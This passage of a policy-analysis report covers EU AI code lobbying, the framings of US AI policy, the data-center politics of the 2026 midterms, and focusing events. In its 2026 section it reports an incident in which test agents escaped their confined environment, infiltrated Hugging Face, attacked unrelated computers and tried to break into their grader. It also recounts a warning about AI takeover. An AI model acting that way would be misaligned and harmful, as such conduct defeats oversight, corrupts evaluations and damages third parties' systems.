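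Google made the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it objected that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. Google was right about the number of organizations, but Corporate Europe Observatory was describing the quality of their access. There is a reasonable case for separate workshops, because drafters need to learn from developers which tests are feasible. But that doesn't explain why other stakeholders had to wait so long for a meeting of their own.

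The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that consultancies helping with the drafting had conflicts of interest, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had received a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

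### What changed between drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared successive drafts with what companies had asked for.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright checks | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
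| Copyright infringement through a model | A prohibition on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

The strongest evidence of company influence is the change in how the code treated discrimination risk. Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make this risk optional, and the next draft did so. We know the request, its date and the result, which is more than is available in most studies of American comments, but we don't know the drafters' reasons. The companies argued that the code went beyond the Act, and the chairs may have found that legally persuasive.

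Governments also pressed the Commission. The US Mission to the EU sent it a letter opposing the code. Because the law is vague, supporters and opponents of stricter rules could both accuse the drafters of departing from it. Members of the European Parliament who had worked for stricter rules wrote to the Commission in March 2025, protesting that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, ANSA (2025) reported. Meta later said that the final code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

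Companies also resisted outside evaluation of their models, but the final code kept it, with exceptions. Even so, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was still giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting.

### Signing, enforcement and delay

The European Commission published the code in July 2025 and needed companies to sign it, which gave the companies leverage. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the developers the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to offer "enough to get them to sign". Companies also benefited from signing, because the Commission promised signatories simpler compliance and said it would focus its enforcement on whether they kept to the code.

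Twenty-six companies had signed the European Commission's AI code by August 1, 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, even though the third draft had moved toward the industry's demands, and major Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. Developers that don't sign must still obey the AI Act. By February 2026, the code had 29 signatories, and the AI Office had set up a group with them to discuss how to apply it, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

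It is unclear who can correct the code if it departs from the law. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to exempt developers, in some circumstances, from the Act's requirement to keep information on their models' energy use. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked for a first meeting by March 20, 2026 (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

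The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

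The delays have mainly affected a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for those uses, and by February 2026 its guidelines on them were late. The US government had pushed for a pause in carrying out the Act, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. For signatories, the Commission will mostly check compliance with the code, so the wording that companies and campaigners fought over now affects how the law applies to signatories.

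## How redefining the issue changes who takes part

Consultations let people comment on the questions officials ask, and those questions depend on what officials think AI policy is about. Companies, campaigners and politicians compete to define the issue before the questions are written. A new definition can bring in new participants, as happened with nuclear power. AI is unusually open to redefinition because it touches many policy areas and no single committee or agency has undisputed authority over it.

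### Seven definitions of AI policy

Since 2017, American debate has used at least seven definitions.

| What AI policy is about | Who promotes this definition | Officials who gain a say | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Developers, investors, the Trump White House | Science and commerce agencies | Research funding, workforce training, few restrictions |
| Competition with China | Defense contractors, security officials, some developers | Defense committees, export control officials | Military purchases, limits on chip exports, faster construction |
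| Ethics and discrimination | Civil rights and consumer groups, academics | Civil rights, insurance and employment regulators | Tests for bias, reporting duties |
| Catastrophic risk | Safety researchers and campaigners, Anthropic | Government testing institutes | Model testing, safety frameworks, incident reports |
| Child safety | Family and religious groups, politicians in both parties | Governors, state legislators, courts | Limits on chatbots, lawsuits |
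| Jobs | Workers, some politicians | Labor and tax committees | Retraining, taxes on automation |
| Data centers and power bills | Residents, local campaigners, candidates in both parties | Utility commissions, county boards, governors | Construction bans, making companies pay for power |

The first two definitions favor people who build AI or sell it to the military. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* describes a White House meeting on AI infrastructure in September 2024 that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, but no academics or civil society groups. Thirteen of the 22 reported guests at Senator Schumer's first AI forum a year earlier were technology chief executives. The heads of Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the US military, stressed AI's potential in war and the threat from China to a House Armed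 Services subcommittee. Officials planning data centers have good reason to invite the companies that build them, but people who aren't invited can't raise objections at the meeting.

Defining the issue as a race with China can justify lighter rules for AI companies at home, but it can also justify the export controls that cost Nvidia sales.

Early federal AI policy often discussed ethics, but ethics had less effect on the remedies. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analyzed 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. Many raised ethics in their statements of purpose, but most of the remedies were traditional, such as research funding, workforce training and access to data. The documents often justified action on privacy or trust as a way to get more consumers to use AI. Almost all called for public participation, yet most concrete recommendations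 named industry or government experts.

People worried about catastrophic risk face a different problem, because few voters have experienced it. The Israeli news site ynet (2026), summarizing a Politico investigation, attributes safety campaigners' success in the 2026 midterm elections to turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns about jobs, children online and, above all, data centers.

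Child safety can split Republicans in the way Schattschneider described. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quoted Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who wanted President Trump to hear from child-safety groups, religious Americans and workers instead of relying on an adviser close to Big Tech. The issue can also bring in officials who can act without a new AI law. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, sued the chatbot company Character AI over harm to children and over chatbots posing as medical professionals, according to ynet.

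Concern about jobs can help either side of the debate over AI. *Data centres to deepfakes* (Birnbaum and Allison, 2026) reported that voters told pollsters they feared AI would eventually take their jobs. But many unions support data centers, which create thousands of short-term construction jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### What Congress picked up from the public, 2017 to 2019

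In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether public attention to AI affects what members of Congress talk about. He collected 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He searched them for keywords linked to three definitions, which he calls frames. A text could match several frames or none.

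| Share of texts matching each frame | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Tweets by members of Congress | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 90% | 68% | 69% |

An article is much longer than a tweet and so more likely to contain a keyword, which means the newspaper's high figures don't show that it cared more about every frame. The trends over time are more useful. In three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame grew from almost none to about half, and the competition frame's share grew from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, the ethics share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent.

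Schiff first compared the three groups in pairs, week by week, after adjusting for trends and for the tendency of one week to resemble the last. In weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI, 22 percent above their usual level. For tweets about innovation, the increase was 20 percent. The estimates for ethics (13 percent) and competition (4 percent) were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A similar rise in congressional tweeting went with only 2 percent more public tweets.

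He then used a model that predicts each group's attention from the attention of all three groups over the previous two weeks. Public attention explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention, while Congress had no such effect on the public. Again, the pattern appeared for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition.

These models show only that one series helps to predict another, not that it causes the other. If a company releases an impressive AI product on a Friday, enthusiasts might tweet about it that evening and congressional offices the following week. The public would then lead Congress in the data even if nobody in Congress had read the public's tweets. Schiff accepts that outside events could explain some of the results, though he thinks this less likely where influence appears to run only one way. But a shared cause can also produce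 a one-way pattern if one group reacts faster.

The study did not detect an effect for ethics, but that doesn't prove Congress ignored the public's ethical concerns. Members of Congress together posted only about two tweets a week on ethics, and the estimate of 13 percent is not clearly different from the 20 percent for innovation. People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are also a poor sample of voters, and tweets by members of Congress show what they talk about, not how they vote.

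### Subsystem shopping in an Idaho bill

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied state lawmaking between 2019 and 2022, before the parties had settled positions on AI. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, or about 2 percent. The results are rough because so few replied and because Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all legislators.

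Democrats and Republicans differed little on two general questions. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about methods, with 67 percent of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

The researchers also studied the hearings, debates and votes behind new laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They saw legislators and lobbyists attach AI to whichever existing policy area was most politically favorable, a tactic they named subsystem shopping. Unlike venue shopping, which tries to change which body decides, subsystem shopping can take place within the same legislature. It changes what the bill is about, which affects which witnesses come and which party loyalties matter.

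Idaho's 2019 law covers algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Chaney, at first wanted proof that these tools were free of bias. At the committee hearing, supporters warned of racial bias. Another representative denied that there was any, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys said the existing bail system caused real unfairness, while the problem with algorithms was theoretical.

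Chaney and his allies then stressed a different problem: outsiders could not see how the tools weighed each factor. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, and the testimony interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The debate had moved from criminal justice, where the parties already disagreed about race, to how the government uses AI. The bill narrowly passed the committee. Chaney agreed to amend it, and the legislature unanimously passed a version that dropped the bias requirement and opened the tools' documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets.

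The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill, and its director testified for it. Bail insurers lose business when courts release more defendants without bail, so the group wanted the competing technology regulated. Republicans could therefore support the bill without opposing business as a whole.

The Idaho case clearly illustrates the tactic, but it doesn't prove that the tactic won the vote. Removing the bias requirement also removed what opponents disliked most, so the weaker bill might have passed easily under its original description.

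Two Colorado laws drew different participants. When the legislature debated discrimination in insurance pricing in 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the bill, and ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later the legislature considered limits on facial recognition in policing and schools. All six academic witnesses supported the bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one. According to Jacobson and colleagues, combining policing with schools kept the debate from becoming a standard argument about crime. The lack of united industry opposition probably mattered too.

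### Why bipartisan agreement narrowed

Agreement became harder as proposals became more specific. In 2019 Illinois passed a bill, with support from both parties, that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

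Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was superficial. Democrats could accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans could accept it because it implicitly approved the use of AI or headed off a stricter one. Once Democrats proposed the next step, the two sides no longer had the same reason to cooperate. Developers also became better organized. In Colorado, Clearview had little lobbying experience and got no consistent support from the police who used its products.

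This is a plausible account of how agreement broke down, but the detailed evidence ends in 2022 and covers only bills that became law. Bills that died because of partisan conflict might show a different pattern.

### From local zoning to national politics

Data centers then united many voters across party lines. The large buildings that house AI computers need land, water and a great deal of electricity, so residents could see the burden without knowing anything about the models inside. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) cites figures from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Local opposition blocked or delayed 16 projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and 17 projects worth $98 billion from March to June 2025. Construction was also growing quickly, so part of the increase may reflect more projects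 to oppose.

Local officials and utility regulators usually make the decisions about data centers and electricity rates, and they became political targets first. In an October 2025 race for a county board in Virginia, both candidates wanted to ban new data centers (Weigel, 2025, *As electricity bills rise, candidates in both parties blame data centers*). The next month, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electric utility. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, told WIRED that affordability was voters' main concern and data centers were a very close second.

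Candidates for higher office then took up the issue, often proposing similar remedies. Abigail Spanberger, the Democratic candidate for governor of Virginia, said in 2025 that technology companies should "pay their own way" for electricity. According to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026), both candidates in Ohio's 2026 race for governor proposed measures: the Democrat Amy Acton a temporary, conditional halt to new data center projects, and the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy a requirement that companies cover their neighbors' power bills. In Wyoming, the Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

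The industry tried to turn the discussion back to jobs. Common Dreams' *Big Tech Ramps Up Propaganda Blitz* (2025), citing Politico, reported that Meta spent at least $5 million in a month on television advertisements about its investment and jobs. They aired in Washington and nine state capitals, which suggests that Meta was partly trying to reach officials. President Trump also defended data centers for their jobs and tax revenue but admitted that they needed "a little public relations help", according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* quotes the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, which blamed the companies and wrote that campaigns "cannot fix the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy".

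### Counting the advertisements

Campaign advertisements about data centers increased sharply in 2026, but the published counts measure different things. Three use data from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising: AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), and Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026). ynet credits its figures to Politico. *The AI Election* (2026) comes from Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies. Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026) reports a count by the Absecon Group.

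| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AdImpact | Broadcast ads about data centers, to late August 2026 | Over 15,000 airings, $7.6 million |
| NPR | Ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate, January to August 2026 | Over $45 million; 127 Democratic and 67 Republican ads |
| Otterbein and Thompson | Ads about data centers in the general election | $173 million, of which Democrats spent $140 million |
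| ynet, crediting Politico | Democratic ads mentioning data centers | None in 2020–2024, 659 in the 2026 cycle |
| Tech Oversight | Races with Democratic ads on technology companies and AI | 136 races, by some estimates $60 million |
| Greenwood | Candidates running digital ads about data centers | More than 700 |

ynet also gives 387 ads that directly attacked large technology companies and total spending of more than $103 million. The gap between AdImpact's $7.6 million and NPR's $45 million probably comes from the difference between broadcast ads about data centers and all ads that mention them. In late August AdImpact's narrower figure was only 0.25 percent of the spending it had sorted by issue, so data centers were still a small subject in national advertising a little over two months before the election.

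Spending was almost equal between the parties in NPR's data, but Democrats accounted for about 80 percent of the general election total. The two figures cover different periods and races, so they can't show exactly how fast the issue moved toward the Democrats. Members of Congress were already divided over data centers, with Republicans averaging 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Voters were less divided. In a June poll cited by NPR, two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data center in their community.

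AdImpact told Otterbein and Thompson that it could not identify any ads that openly promoted data centers. But Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) describes at least $2.54 million in Ohio television ads that praised the jobs data centers bring. Build American AI, a group linked to the industry's main super PAC, bought them as "non-candidate issue ads", which may be why AdImpact missed them.

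Campaigns normally test a message before spending heavily on it, as Tech Oversight points out. The counts are therefore good evidence of what campaigns thought would win votes, but they don't show that the ads changed anyone's vote.

### Who joined, and what they want

Residents who might never have commented on a federal AI rule came to local meetings about data centers. In southern New Jersey, hundreds attended council and planning meetings to oppose one project, according to The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026). Jeff Van Drew, the district's Republican congressman, had supported the project before backing away from it. He lost by three points after winning by 17 two years earlier. Democrats gained seats across the country that night, so the data center may not have decided the race.

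Other communities voted on data centers directly. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against the industry, while *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) puts the count at 44 of 47. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements.

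These measures could slow frontier AI by limiting where companies can build data centers. After the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026). But none of the local measures requires a developer to test a model or report an incident.

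Campaigners disagree about how far the anger over data centers extends. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that data centers are a "physical manifestation" of wider distrust of technology companies. If she is right, safety advocates would have lasting allies. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer was to allow data centers if they pay for their own energy. If that is what most opponents want, companies could satisfy them by paying more for electricity, and safety advocates would lose many of their new allies before Congress voted on a rule for frontier models.

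## How warnings, incidents and press attention open the agenda

By the summer of 2026, data centers had given many voters a reason to distrust AI companies. In September, people at those companies warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone, and three weeks later President Trump and six companies signed a safety accord. In 2023, alarm after the release of ChatGPT similarly led to company pledges and an executive order. In each case, attention may have changed what officials worked on, what they asked companies to do, or only how soon they acted.

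### Disasters, open windows and fading interest

The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or shows that worse harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. That timing threatens a policy monopoly. When a problem builds slowly, insiders usually hear about it first and can settle on an explanation before anyone else asks for one.

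An event also needs organized groups ready to use it. Environmental groups campaigned after oil spills, while few groups campaigned about hurricanes. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 18 months. Congress had been arguing over oil spill liability for more than a decade, so the spill mainly affected when the law passed. It also helped campaigners win a requirement for double hulls on new tankers.

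John Kingdon's three streams, which Khanal and his co-authors applied to technology companies, help to explain why the timing of policy can change more than its content. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon argued that the streams develop largely separately and that a policy window opens when they meet. A crisis or an election can open a window. Windows usually close before anyone can write a serious plan from scratch, so officials turn to one that specialists have already worked out. Campaigners without a finished proposal may therefore lose the opportunity to others.

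In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. Experts know about the problem long before the public does. Then a dramatic event causes public alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem. People gradually learn what the fix would cost and that many of them benefit from the problem's causes. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and attention moves to a newer issue. Agencies and programs set up during the alarm often survive, and the old problem can briefly become news again.

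Downs expected this pattern when most people don't suffer from the problem themselves. He thought concern about pollution would fade more slowly than usual, because people could see it and could blame a few powerful companies. By that reasoning, public concern about data centers should last longer than concern about catastrophic risk from AI models.

### 2023: from ChatGPT to an executive order

ChatGPT's release harmed nobody, so it doesn't meet Birkland's definition, although Khanal and his co-authors call it a focusing event in a looser sense. It was closer to the waves of enthusiasm that Baumgartner and Jones describe, except that warnings soon followed. In March 2023 an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet,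 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and on May 16 Sam Altman gave his Senate testimony in favor of licensing. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it.

On July 21, 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would let outside experts help test their models before release, protect the weights of unreleased models, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production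 Act of 1950 to make developers tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of its safety tests.

Harris met the companies before the Senate hearing and the extinction statement, so neither can have started the White House's work, though both may have sped it up. Public concern was also rising. The Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38 percent in December 2022. These figures don't show which rules people wanted.

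The pledges gave the White House a ready-made proposal, as Kingdon would expect. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the order as building on them. Biden's staff had an interest in showing steady progress, but the order and the pledges do overlap. The order's most important addition was to turn a promise to share information into a legal duty to report it. So attention affected the order's text as well as its timing, within limits set by what companies had already accepted and what the president could order without Congress.

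Congress held hearings but passed no law on frontier models. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the hearing at which Altman testified. In September 2023 they published a framework that would have required licenses, but it did not advance.

Nine months after Biden signed the order, federal agencies reported that they had finished every task due by then, and Apple had just joined the voluntary commitments. Downs's theory would instead predict that the order withered as interest faded. The order lasted until Trump, after winning the election, revoked it on January 20, 2025. The government testing institute set up in autumn 2023 still exists under a new name, CAISI, and the threshold of 10^26 operations remains in California's SB 53. Legislators introduced that bill's predecessor, SB 1047, a few months after Biden's order.

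### 2026: an incident, a resignation and a call to slow down

NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. The evaluator METR published its investigation on August 26. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, METR found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

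The incident had several features of a focusing event, but nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and details came out over weeks instead of all at once. On ChinaTalk's podcast *Pacing the Frontier*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that in mid-August people had heard about Hugging Face but were much more worried about data centers. But officials were already responding. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the first week of August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models. The government also set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release.

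More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of automated AI development.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

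Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried about what racing would lead companies to do. He had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That figure doesn't show how many American voters the post persuaded, because one person can view a post several times and many X users live outside the United States.

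A resignation harms nobody, but Coxon's post gave people a reason to revisit an incident that many had overlooked, when they were already angry about data centers. Sun thought that AI safety researchers came together in September with left-wing critics who had long suspected that talk of extinction was marketing. She gave Senator Bernie Sanders much of the credit for convincing the left that the risk was real. This is a commentator's judgment, but it fits Birkland's finding that an event has more effect when organized groups are ready to use it.

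In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, but that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

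His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, during training as well as before release. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help because competition law might otherwise forbid such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

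Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within 72 hours and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered his question with Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which holds that companies often seek regulation because it suits them. China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

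Some critics who wanted more regulation also objected. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Another objection was that inspectors could not easily check a limit on the pace of progress, because a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. Amodei's embedded evaluators were partly an answer to this, but they would have to be in place before anyone could enforce a limit.

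### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document committing the companies to four layers of controls. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main clauses:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
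2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The presidents and chief executives of several other companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but named no members.

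The Accord covered some of what Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier, but in a weaker form.

| Subject | Amodei's essay | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no terms of access |
| Pace of development | Limits agreed among companies, with government support | Nothing |
| Safety standards | Common standards for frontier companies in democracies | Regular meetings to set standards and best practices |
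| Legal force | Governments should require embedded evaluators at other companies | A sentence saying that laws or regulations may make sense "over time" |

Mark Zuckerberg made the signers' case, calling it a significant step that every major American developer had accepted internal controls and several layers of review (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The Accord also covered companies that had not volunteered for outside scrutiny on Amodei's terms, and it took days instead of the years a law might need. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

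Critics objected to the loose wording. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall said that the Accord let companies define safety for themselves and set no consequences for breaking it. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that it leaves terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and gives no way to measure them. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that it never mentions slowing down, Nautilus reported. These criticisms mostly describe the text accurately. The Accord could still be useful, because an auditor with good access could find serious problems, but the company decides whether to grant that access.

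Trump also tried to change what Baumgartner and Jones call the policy image of AI, from one of threat to one of progress. His order renamed AI "Super Intelligence," a term researchers use for systems that surpass humans in every respect, which many of them fear. He used the term to celebrate products already on sale.

### Congress under pressure

Congress took notice quickly but did not pass a law before the midterm elections. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that on September 15, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, the two senators had spent more than three years on the subject and had a proposal ready when a window opened.

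Separate bipartisan talks in the Senate were already under way when Coxon resigned. Two days later the negotiators were disagreeing about how far a bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The report came out that morning, before the signing ceremony, so the Accord can't have caused the stall unless senators were holding back because they expected it. The Accord may still have made it easier for reluctant senators to leave the talks stalled.

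Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had also proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two colleagues, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In the week of the Accord, a Republican objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate, although two of his bills on other subjects passed (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, so a single senator can block this shortcut however much attention the bill gets.

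The Hugging Face incident did not unite the people who wanted action. On September 30 Hawley said he would introduce legislation making companies liable for damage caused by agents they had designed recklessly. He rejected the antitrust exemption that Amodei's second step might need, and he opposed giving the companies a role in writing the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Someone alarmed by the incident could support either plan, but the plans conflict because Hawley wanted the companies to face lawsuits separately and Amodei wanted them to coordinate.

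### From the Accord to the December deadlines

The administration kept working on the Accord after the signing. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

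On December 3 its members met the six companies and set dates. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place by December 31. The minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then.

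Now that the Accord has dates, anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But the auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies will set those standards themselves, and the board review is only a target. A company could therefore meet every deadline with controls that an outside expert would consider weak.

### Agenda, text or timing in 2026

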